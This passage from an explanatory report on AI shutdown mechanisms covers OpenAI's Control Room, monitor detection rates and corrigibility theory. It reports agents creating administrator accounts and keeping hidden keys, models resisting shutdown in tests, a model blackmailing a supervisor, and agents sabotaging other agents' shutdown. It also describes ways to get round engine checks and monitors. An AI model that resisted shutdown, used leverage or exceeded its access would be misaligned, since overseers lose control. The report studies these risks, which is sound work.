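Businesses that use other companies' models can also prepare for a shutdown. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises them to give every agent workload its own identity on the cloud platform, so that staff can revoke one without affecting the others. If forty agents share a password, staff have to cut off all forty to stop one that misbehaves.

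An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, so stopping everything would do more damage than the incident. He says firms should learn to revoke specific access instead. This is a good argument for narrow switches, but a weaker one against keeping a broad switch in reserve. He is probably right that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the RubyGems campaign, but stopping the agents early would have reduced the number of packages they published.

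Blocking an account stops a person from using one model, but they can open another account or go to a competitor. The company also has to notice the misuse, which is hard when a request for an attack looks like a request for a security test. Once the company notices, however, an AI system that people use through an account is the easiest kind to stop.

### Agents in the developer's own cluster

A developer testing its own agents controls nearly every level in the table, so stopping them should be almost as easy, but in July OpenAI took nine days to stop every version of the model. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of processes that the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made. Later that day they blocked the test from running and cut off most of its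 network access. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found the version it had missed.

Ending the test was quick, but finding everything the agents had set up around it took longer. They had obtained a key that let them create new administrator credentials at any time, so they did not need to leave a program running that staff could find and stop. Ending only the agents' processes would have left the key for the next group to use.

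In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system it had already deployed across its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works.

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identification number.
2. The job includes this number whenever it asks a model for output.
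3. Before answering, the software running the model (the inference engine) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The models halt at most 35 seconds after the instruction. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the engines don't have to check every request afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output.

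Control Room's register of jobs may be more useful than its speed, because a complete list of running jobs should make OpenAI less likely to overlook a version of a model again. However, Control Room stops only the model's output. The job's own code keeps running, as does any program that an agent has already written and started elsewhere. The system also relies on the engines to request permission. An agent with the administrator rights that some agents gained in July might be able to alter an engine or copy the weights to a machine that never requests permission.

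Control Room covers research, where OpenAI thought the need was greatest. The company says its systems for serving customers are more centralised and already have tools for a quick shutdown, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*.

### The time available

A shutdown succeeds only if

*detection time* + *decision time* + *execution time* < *time to irreversible harm or escape*

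where escape means spreading to computers that the switch does not reach. All the times run from the system's first dangerous action. Control Room limits the third term to 35 seconds, which helps little if the first two take days.

OpenAI has also tried to shorten those two. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. According to Axios, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. CyberScoop instead reports that staff receive the alert within 30 minutes of the problem, and that the work pauses automatically if they do not resolve it. If both 30-minute limits apply, the total is an hour and 35 seconds.

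A shutdown that took an hour would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents took almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. It would have been far too slow in the October attack on Perplexity, where the attacker's agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its peak. At that rate, the agent could send more than 2,100 requests during the 35 seconds alone. A developer therefore cannot call its shutdown "fast enough" without specifying the harm it is meant to prevent.

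Staff can gain time by acting on warning signs before harm occurs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made this claim after studying the incident, and monitors may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. Anthropic tested its own monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. They missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times each. Their average detection rate was therefore between 23% and 47%.

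Decisions are slow partly because people have not agreed on what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a real warning and let the test continue.

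An automatic stop works without anyone having to decide, and OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But false alarms would also trigger it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors raise 100 alerts a week, 98 of them false, and each alert pauses a research job for half an hour. The company loses 49 hours of work on harmless jobs, which is probably tolerable. If each of those false alarms instead paused a model that millions of customers were using, the product would be useless. Automatic stops therefore suit narrow actions, while people will probably have to decide on broad ones.

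### Refineries and stock exchanges

An emergency system in a refinery or chemical plant meets the timing condition by design. Engineers know how quickly pressure can rise in a tank and choose a valve that closes faster than that. They set the limit in advance so that nobody has to debate it during an accident. They also often choose valves that move to the safe position if the power fails. Control Room likewise halts the models if it breaks down.

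The comparison between a refinery and an AI system fails in several ways. No gauge measures how dangerous an AI agent's behaviour is. A refinery stays in one place, whereas an AI system may be able to copy itself to other computers. Engineers also know what a safe state looks like in a refinery, such as a closed valve and a cooling tank, but stopping an AI system that helps to balance a power grid may itself be dangerous.

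Trading halts on stock exchanges are a closer parallel to an AI shutdown, because trading is electronic, very fast and spread across many firms. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The index and the thresholds are public, so everyone can plan for a halt.

AI has no such index, and no exchange that all the activity passes through. It is also harder to know when to resume. A trading halt ends after a set time, on the assumption that traders have had time to think, but a misbehaving agent will be just as dangerous after 15 minutes unless someone has changed it or its surroundings. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests too early.

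In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, propose putting circuit breakers on the systems that an AI might damage, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. These could limit the harm even if nobody knew which AI system was responsible or where it was running.

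### Whether developers have practised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung made voluntary safety commitments. CNET's *AI 'Kill Switch' Promised by Tech Heavyweights* described these as an agreement to build a kill switch. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's Jack Clark told the BBC in September 2026 that most major laboratories could already "pull the plug" on their systems. He also asked whether an outsider could verify this.

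Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more doubtful. He told Mother Jones in August that it is unclear whether the leading companies can turn off their most advanced models entirely. As far as he knew, none had publicly reported anything like a fire drill for a shutdown. He and Clark may both be right, since a company can have a shutdown mechanism that it has never tested under pressure.

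Control Room is better evidence than Clark's general statement because OpenAI specified what it stops and how quickly. But the 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself, and a rehearsal would also test whether staff can notice a problem, identify the right jobs and reach the right people. No developer appears to have reported a full drill between Casper's comment and late November, and the nearest thing to a test was the real response in July.

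Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a possible *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because a group may find ways to continue that a single agent would not.

Governments also need to rehearse. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acting as the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to establish was who or what was behind the attack, because this would affect how other countries responded.

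Ordinary businesses seem less prepared to shut down AI agents than the software company Kiteworks expected. It forecast that in 2026, 60% of organisations would have no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The figure was 79% in its survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, ITPro reports.

### A copy on unknown servers

Every control described so far depends on an owner who is willing to use it, and an open-weight model has thousands of owners. Its developer can remove the download page, but people who already have the weights can run them on their own machines, without an account that can be closed or an engine that requires permission to run the model. They can also remove any shutdown code the developer included, because they choose the software that runs the model. Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same and has a good reason to hide.

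Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and private networks as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said. A court could order everyone who has a copy to stop running it, but it would not know who they are.

An ordinary copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it, so police can look for that person as they would in any other crime. The largest models also need many specialised chips, which limits where a copy can run well. A model that copied itself from server to server would be much harder to stop. Casper thought in August that such models might be only months away, and that the kill switches in the federal bills could not shut them down.

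Barnett and colleagues describe how authorities could try to shut the system down. They would first have to trace it to physical machines, for example through its internet addresses. They could slow its spread by having cloud providers, online banks and freelance job sites check that their customers are human. Shutting it down would be fairly straightforward if it were confined to data centres. If it had spread to large numbers of personal computers, Barnett and colleagues consider it unclear whether a shutdown is technically possible.

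A nearly complete search would not be enough. Suppose a system has made 10,000 copies of itself and doubles their number every day. If investigators find and erase 99%, the remaining 100 copies will become 12,800 within a week.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. A chip would stop when its licence expired, so officials could in principle shut down servers that nobody had located. They would still not know which chip was running the dangerous copy of the AI system, so they might have to refuse renewal to everyone whose work they could not verify. Older chips would keep working without a licence.

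People disagree about how close this technology is to being ready. According to Axios, the think tank says that versions already exist and need hardening against tampering. Barnett and colleagues give hardware controls of this kind their lowest rating, for ideas without a working prototype. The Indian Express reports that such changes to chip designs could take years. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objects that the controls would make American chips more expensive and less competitive. Castro also argues that customers at home and abroad would worry that the US government could turn off their computers without their agreement.

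### Proposals for a much wider halt

Barnett and colleagues focus mainly on how governments could halt dangerous AI work around the world. They rate 35 measures by how ready the technology is. By their estimate, tracking new chip shipments and imposing controls at data centres face no technical obstacle, but hardware-based tracking of chip locations is far from ready. They describe these ratings as preliminary.

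In one plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", governments do little until AI has caused serious harm, then shut down the immediate threat and start monitoring AI chips worldwide. Another plan would stop the production of advanced AI chips, which only a few dozen factories make. Rival countries could verify that production had stopped fairly easily, for example from satellite images. But this plan would not stop systems already running, so it would not help in an emergency. The paper recommends tracking chips internationally soon, because tracking becomes harder as more chips spread around the world. It also acknowledges that the measures would greatly expand government authority over AI development.

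In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered a still more extreme case, a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. He examined three responses that the United States might be able to launch alone and at short notice. He left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimistic findings do not apply to smaller incidents.

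The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send an electromagnetic pulse through electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse inside about tenfold, and data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulse would probably badly damage power grids and harm the people who depend on them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

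The second is to shut down the internet. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it.

- The largest network operators could all withdraw the routing information that tells data where to go. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
- The organisations that run the internet's central address directory could turn it off. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead.
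- Workers could disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest of these buildings and some key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of critical infrastructure. It would contain the AI, but people would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet.

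The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer thought these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and less destructive, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI under tight control may be too limited to succeed, but giving it more freedom risks creating a second rogue AI. The hunter/killer AI might have more computing power than its target, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its resources.

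Vermeer concluded that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention essential. He also recommended that countries plan together before a crisis. His three options looked so bad partly because he assumed the United States would act alone and in a hurry. With an agreement in place, several governments could cut off networks and data centres in their own regions at the same time, with less damage to everything else.

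## Whether AI systems would resist being shut down

Unlike a refinery, an AI system might act to keep itself running, because a system working towards a goal will usually fail to reach it once someone switches it off. Theorists have argued since 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. In 2025, experimenters began to report this behaviour in language models. The rates they report range from 0% to 99% depending on the set-up, and they disagree about the cause.

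### Self-preservation as a means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that having a goal is enough to make a machine protect itself, even without a fear of death, because staying on helps it reach the goal. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, later gave the example of a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Philosophers call self-preservation an *instrumentally convergent* goal because it helps achieve many different final goals. Money is similar, since people who want very different things can all use more of it.

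The philosopher Thorstad (2026) raises two objections to the argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. First, a system may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying on could then help a robot fetch coffee but conflict with its owner's wishes, and the argument doesn't settle which goal would win. Second, the argument has to show that a system would resist shutdown when its actions are about to cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would also prevent the system from achieving many goals. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee for its owner if the catastrophe kills the owner.

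Thorstad is right that the argument needs more premises to support a forecast of human extinction, but it needs fewer to predict trouble with a system that has one narrow task and little reason to care about anything else. An agent taking a test is closer to that situation.

### What a corrigible system would do

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting. Nate Soares and three colleagues set out four requirements in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system

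1. tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off,
2. does not manipulate or deceive them,
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and
4. preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A system could meet the first requirement and fail the third. It might stop whenever someone presses the button but do nothing when it notices the button's cable has come loose.

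Soares and his colleagues tried to add this behaviour to a system that already has a goal by making it indifferent to shutdown. Suppose a system expects to achieve 7 units of value if it keeps running and 0 if someone shuts it down. If the designer adds a bonus of 7 for being shut down, the system gains nothing by preventing shutdown, but it also gains nothing by repairing a broken shutdown button. If the designer mistakenly sets the bonus at 8, the system will try to get itself shut down. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best result of this approach was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

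### What Thornley proved

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) stated the difficulty more precisely. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely.

Suppose the agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 4. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it. If it interferes, it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

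| Choice | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Make a press less likely | 10% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Make a press more likely | 90% | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The agent therefore interferes to stay on. If it valued being shut down more than continuing to run, it would press the button itself. Thornley's first theorem generalises this. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed to what it expects when it is, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. It will reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

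The proof rests on six assumptions, which Thorstad lists. Five of them concern how a rational agent chooses:

- its preference between two options doesn't change when a third becomes available,
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C,
- it prefers a higher chance of a better result,
- it doesn't care if one outcome is swapped for another it likes equally, and
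- it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.

Philosophers dispute several of these assumptions, but the sixth matters most for shutdown. It is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Many people do care about their own actions as well as the results. An employee may refuse to forge a signature even when the forgery would help the company and nobody would find out. The theorem would not apply to an agent that objected to tampering in the same way.

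Thorstad also gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but has a different preference once asked to drop it. If designers could build an agent whose preferences depended on requests in this way, its general wish to keep working would be little help in predicting whether it would stop when asked.

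The theorem shows that an agent with ordinary, consistent preferences about results will not end up neutral about its off switch by accident, but it doesn't show that shutdown is impossible. Designers can use it to identify which assumptions they might try to break. Thorstad warns that the technical solutions proposed so far impose a high "safety tax", meaning that the agent does its ordinary work less well.

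### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions in which a system would have its own reason to leave its off switch alone. They imagined a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. If the robot is switched off, by itself or by the person, the outcome is worth 0.

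Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does better by deferring because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks. The difference of 2 is the expected loss the person prevents.

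Real people make mistakes. If the person errs at rate *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one equally often, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.1 × *e* × (−20) = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than 7 only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Most of the loss from the person's errors, 9*e* out of 11*e*, comes from blocking good actions.

The 18% limit depends on how confident the robot is that the action is good. The next table varies only that confidence and keeps the payoffs the same.

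| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 70% confident will defer to someone who is wrong almost half the time. At 99.9% confidence it will overrule anyone who is wrong more than about twice in a thousand decisions, and at 100% it will defer only to someone who is never wrong.

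The robot bases its calculation on its own estimate of how likely the action is to be good, which may be wrong. Suppose the action is good 90% of the time, the robot estimates 99%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it bypasses the person. At the true 90%, acting is worth 7 and deferring 8.45. The robot shares the person's goals completely but still does harm because it trusts its own judgement too much. Overestimating the person's error rate can also lead it to bypass them.

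Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

where *s* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's doubt and the person's good sense. The second is what the robot would lose if the interruptions were random, as if lightning had struck it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises the result as a warning about a robot that is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

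Too much doubt about what people want makes a robot less useful. A robot that asks permission for everything is safe but nearly useless, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. A robot should also sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

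The hardest part of the problem lies in two assumptions. The first is that the robot wants what is good for the person, so it treats the person's decision as evidence about its own goal. A robot that only wanted a high test score would learn nothing about that goal from being switched off, and would have no reason to allow it. The second is that the person is the robot's only source of information. Otherwise, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide.

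The model adds a reason for Wiener's concern about machines that work faster than people can follow. Operators who can't keep up with a system will make more mistakes about it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they let a test continue. In the game, a higher error rate gives even a well-meaning system more reason to bypass its operators. Giving operators better information therefore helps them use the switch well and gives the system more reason to let them use it.

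### Palisade's maths test

Language models are not built to calculate the value of deferring, so theorems about ideal agents can't establish what they will do. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirteen leading models by giving each a series of maths problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

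Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He does not find this very surprising, because Palisade had told them to finish a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown mattered more.

When the user's message included an instruction to accept shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the message also gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

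Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97% under the stricter wording. The difference is probably due to where Palisade put the instruction. Developers can give a model standing instructions in a *system prompt*, separate from the user's message. According to a later replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the models Palisade tested resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt. This is a problem for developers, who would naturally put a shutdown rule there.

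Thorstad thinks the study supports only modest conclusions. It covered a single task in which resistance harmed nobody, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. All the models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates for current models may be higher or lower.

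### Google DeepMind's reanalysis and Palisade's reply

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar test, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each condition and read its written reasoning.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
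|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, with the steps for complying | 100% |
| The same, and the model itself will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure covers only runs in which the model complied immediately. The researchers counted any other response as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three conditions, with about 500 runs each.

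The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival instinct. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when it faced permanent replacement and kept resisting after the maths was done, but none of the three models did either.

The BlueDot replication, a one-week project on o4-mini, supports the same conclusion. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own larger sample. It never resisted in another 100 runs under instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

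A model that never resists shutdown in a test may still resist in rare cases. If it complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, if a company ordered 100,000 agents to stop, about 300 would keep working. Google DeepMind warns that resistance might reappear in a modified test or a much larger sample.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed to find a survival drive. Its researchers also thought the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and suspected that training had taught some of them to put finishing tasks above following instructions. They still disputed part of the reanalysis, because in their own tests the instruction to put shutdown first did not eliminate resistance in every model. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own.

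A weakness of all such experiments is that someone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes almost any behaviour, and probably one that produces it, so readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried. Palisade said in its reply that its result came on about the second attempt. That makes the result less likely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show how often similar situations arise in ordinary use.

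### Whether the explanation is reassuring

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one critic argued that the finding changed little, because a model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its maths is doing what Omohundro predicted. Clear instructions can override this reasoning in one case, but developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance, and training on longer tasks may make the reasoning stronger.

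In reply, one of the researchers distinguished between goals given in a model's instructions and goals the model keeps from task to task. If a model's goals come from its instructions, developers can state limits in plain language and expect the model to follow them. The critic answered that a model could be dangerous without a lasting goal, because it could work out during each new task that avoiding shutdown is useful.

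The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how far written limits can be trusted as models improve. The Hugging Face breach gives the critic some support, because those agents went ahead with an attack they knew was outside their instructions, but it did not test whether they would resist being shut down.

Anthropic's best-known experiment of 2025 put more pressure on the models. In one fictional scenario, Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces, and essentially all of them were willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or even murder to avoid replacement or shutdown. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one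 company's models, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often it would happen, because the scenarios were designed to make misconduct the way to avoid being replaced or shut down.

### Agents that protect other agents

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff of the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, tested 17 models without giving them a task. It put them in situations where one agent could interfere with another's shutdown. Financial Express reports interference in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs and 8.4% of the control runs.

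The agents had no work that a shutdown would interrupt. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers only asked them to explore their surroundings, so that an unfinished task could not explain the result. They then varied the conditions:

| Change in the conditions | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| Shutdown harder to reverse | rose |
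| More agents present | rose |
| Explicit ban on interfering | fell, but not to zero |
| The other agent is unfamiliar | fell |
| Shutdown presented as routine | fell considerably |
| An unrelated task to do | almost disappeared |
| A task that itself triggers the shutdown | rose again |

An average over 17 models can hide large differences between them. If every model had the same number of runs, an average of about 38% could mean that each one interfered in roughly four runs out of ten, or that six or seven always interfered and the rest never did. A company choosing a model would need the rate for each one.

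Other work has found the same tendency. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers told models only that they had worked with another model in the past. Without being instructed to protect that model, the models acted to keep it running at rates of up to 99%. The effect was stronger when the other model had been cooperative, but it also appeared with uncooperative models. The supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reports the same behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two agent tools that programmers use for everyday work. This partly answers the objection that the behaviour appears only in artificial test software, although the scenarios were still invented.

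The presence of another agent also seems to change how a model responds to its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 with and without another agent present. With another agent present, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. Of the four models, some overrode the shutdown strategically, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully. A developer who tested GPT-4o only without another agent present would have seen the 1% rate and might reasonably have concluded that the model could be shut down safely.

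### Rival readings

No single explanation fits all of these results. A desire to survive would explain the blackmail, but not why Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted being wiped and replaced 1,000 times out of 1,000. Models might have a weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions easily outweigh. Google DeepMind does not rule out such a preference, though it considers Palisade's test too noisy to detect it.

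A tendency to finish tasks explains Palisade's results well. If that is the cause, models should resist shutdown when it interrupts their work but not after the work is done, which is what Google DeepMind found. This tendency can't explain why agents with nothing to finish protected one another in the study by Knecht and her colleagues.

Ambiguous instructions account for much of the difference in resistance between prompts. They explain it less well in the conditions where Grok 4 was told to allow the shutdown and still resisted in about 70% of runs. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post compared this to a student who is told before a quiz to hand over the pen if asked, and then hides it.

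Models may also treat the situation as a game or a story. Google DeepMind's researchers compared their test to an escape room, where a sudden announcement that the game will end looks like part of the puzzle. In 33% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of the smaller number of failures that followed an advance warning.

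Role-play could also explain some of the multi-agent results, though this is a guess. The Bulgarian article *ИИ иска право на самозащита* reports that agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford experiments wrote of a "right to self-defence", and that one described the shutdown as attempted murder. Such language is common in science fiction, and the models were presumably trained on a lot of it. An agent with no task may also look for a drama to take part in, which would fit the finding that giving agents unrelated work almost stopped the interference. The researchers stress that the behaviour is a sign of growing autonomy rather than consciousness, and they call for safeguards that the systems cannot bypass.

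Why an AI system resists shutdown affects how to fix the problem. Clearer instructions would help if the original ones were ambiguous, but would do little about a habit learned in training. The reason matters less to the person trying to stop the system, because the shutdown is blocked even if the system mistook the situation for a game.

### A stop outside the model's reach

A shutdown method can depend on the model's cooperation, as when an operator sends it a message to end its work, or it can act on something the model does not control, such as its power supply or the software that runs it. The experiments give good reason not to rely on cooperation alone. In a group of 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board in the Hugging Face case, even Grok 4's best result of 2% resistance would have left about 24 running.

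In Thornley's model, an outside stop is stronger because the agent has less to gain by interfering with it. In the example above, the agent gained 2.4 units by interfering because it could cut the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 10%. If it cannot change that chance, all three choices are worth 7 and interfering gains it nothing. If it can change the chance by only one percentage point, it gains 0.06, and a small penalty for tampering is enough to deter it. Engineers can reduce an AI system's influence over the switch without first solving the harder problem of shaping its preferences.

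The same reasoning applies when developers use AI to supervise AI. etailment notes that shutdown becomes less dependable when people delegate it to other agents, because agents interfered with shutdown in the experiments. OpenAI's Control Room does not need the model's consent, but some of the alerts that lead staff to use it come from an AI monitor. If that monitor treated the agents it watches as partners, it might not raise an alert. A monitor should be safer if it is a different model, has no history with the agents and has a specific job, provided that the conditions that reduced interference in the laboratory also do so in practice.

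A shutdown mechanism can be partly within an AI system's reach, as the administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained in July showed. A system that cannot reach the mechanism may still be able to influence the person who decides on the shutdown. In Anthropic's scenario, Claude 4 threatened the supervisor and never touched the mechanism. Requiring a second person to approve any cancellation of the shutdown would have made the threat less useful.

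A model's willingness to be shut down is still useful as a second safeguard. Developers can state in every set of instructions that shutdown comes first, test models in groups as well as alone, and suspend agents before deleting anything, since models interfered more when shutdown was harder to reverse. This willingness matters most for copies running on computers that nobody can find, because asking such a copy to stop may be the only option left.

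## The case for a shutdown capability, tested premise by premise

Supporters of a shutdown capability base their case on four claims: people can stop some dangerous events early, a stop improvised during an emergency tends to come too late, preparation costs little compared with the loss it might prevent, and being ready keeps options open while experts disagree about the risk. Supporters do not need to predict that AI will turn on people to make this case.

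The Hugging Face breach supports the first two claims. The attack unfolded slowly enough for a well-prepared company to stop it, but OpenAI had to improvise.

The ability to shut a system down can make it worth running when it would otherwise be too risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system would bring $100 million in benefits if it works safely and do $1 billion of damage if it doesn't, and the chance of damage is 12%. The expected value of running it is 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 1,000, or −$32 million, so its developer should leave it off. If shutting it down would prevent half of the damage, the expected value rises to 88 − 60, or $28 million. The developer can then run the system and find out whether the fears were justified. But a company that has a shutdown switch can also end up taking a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

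### The chance that a stop works

For a stop to work, people have to detect the danger, decide to act, carry out the stop and contain the harm, all in time. Containing the harm means reaching everything that is doing damage, including copies on other machines and programs that the system left running. The chance of success is

*P*(detect) × *P*(decide) × *P*(execute) × *P*(contain)

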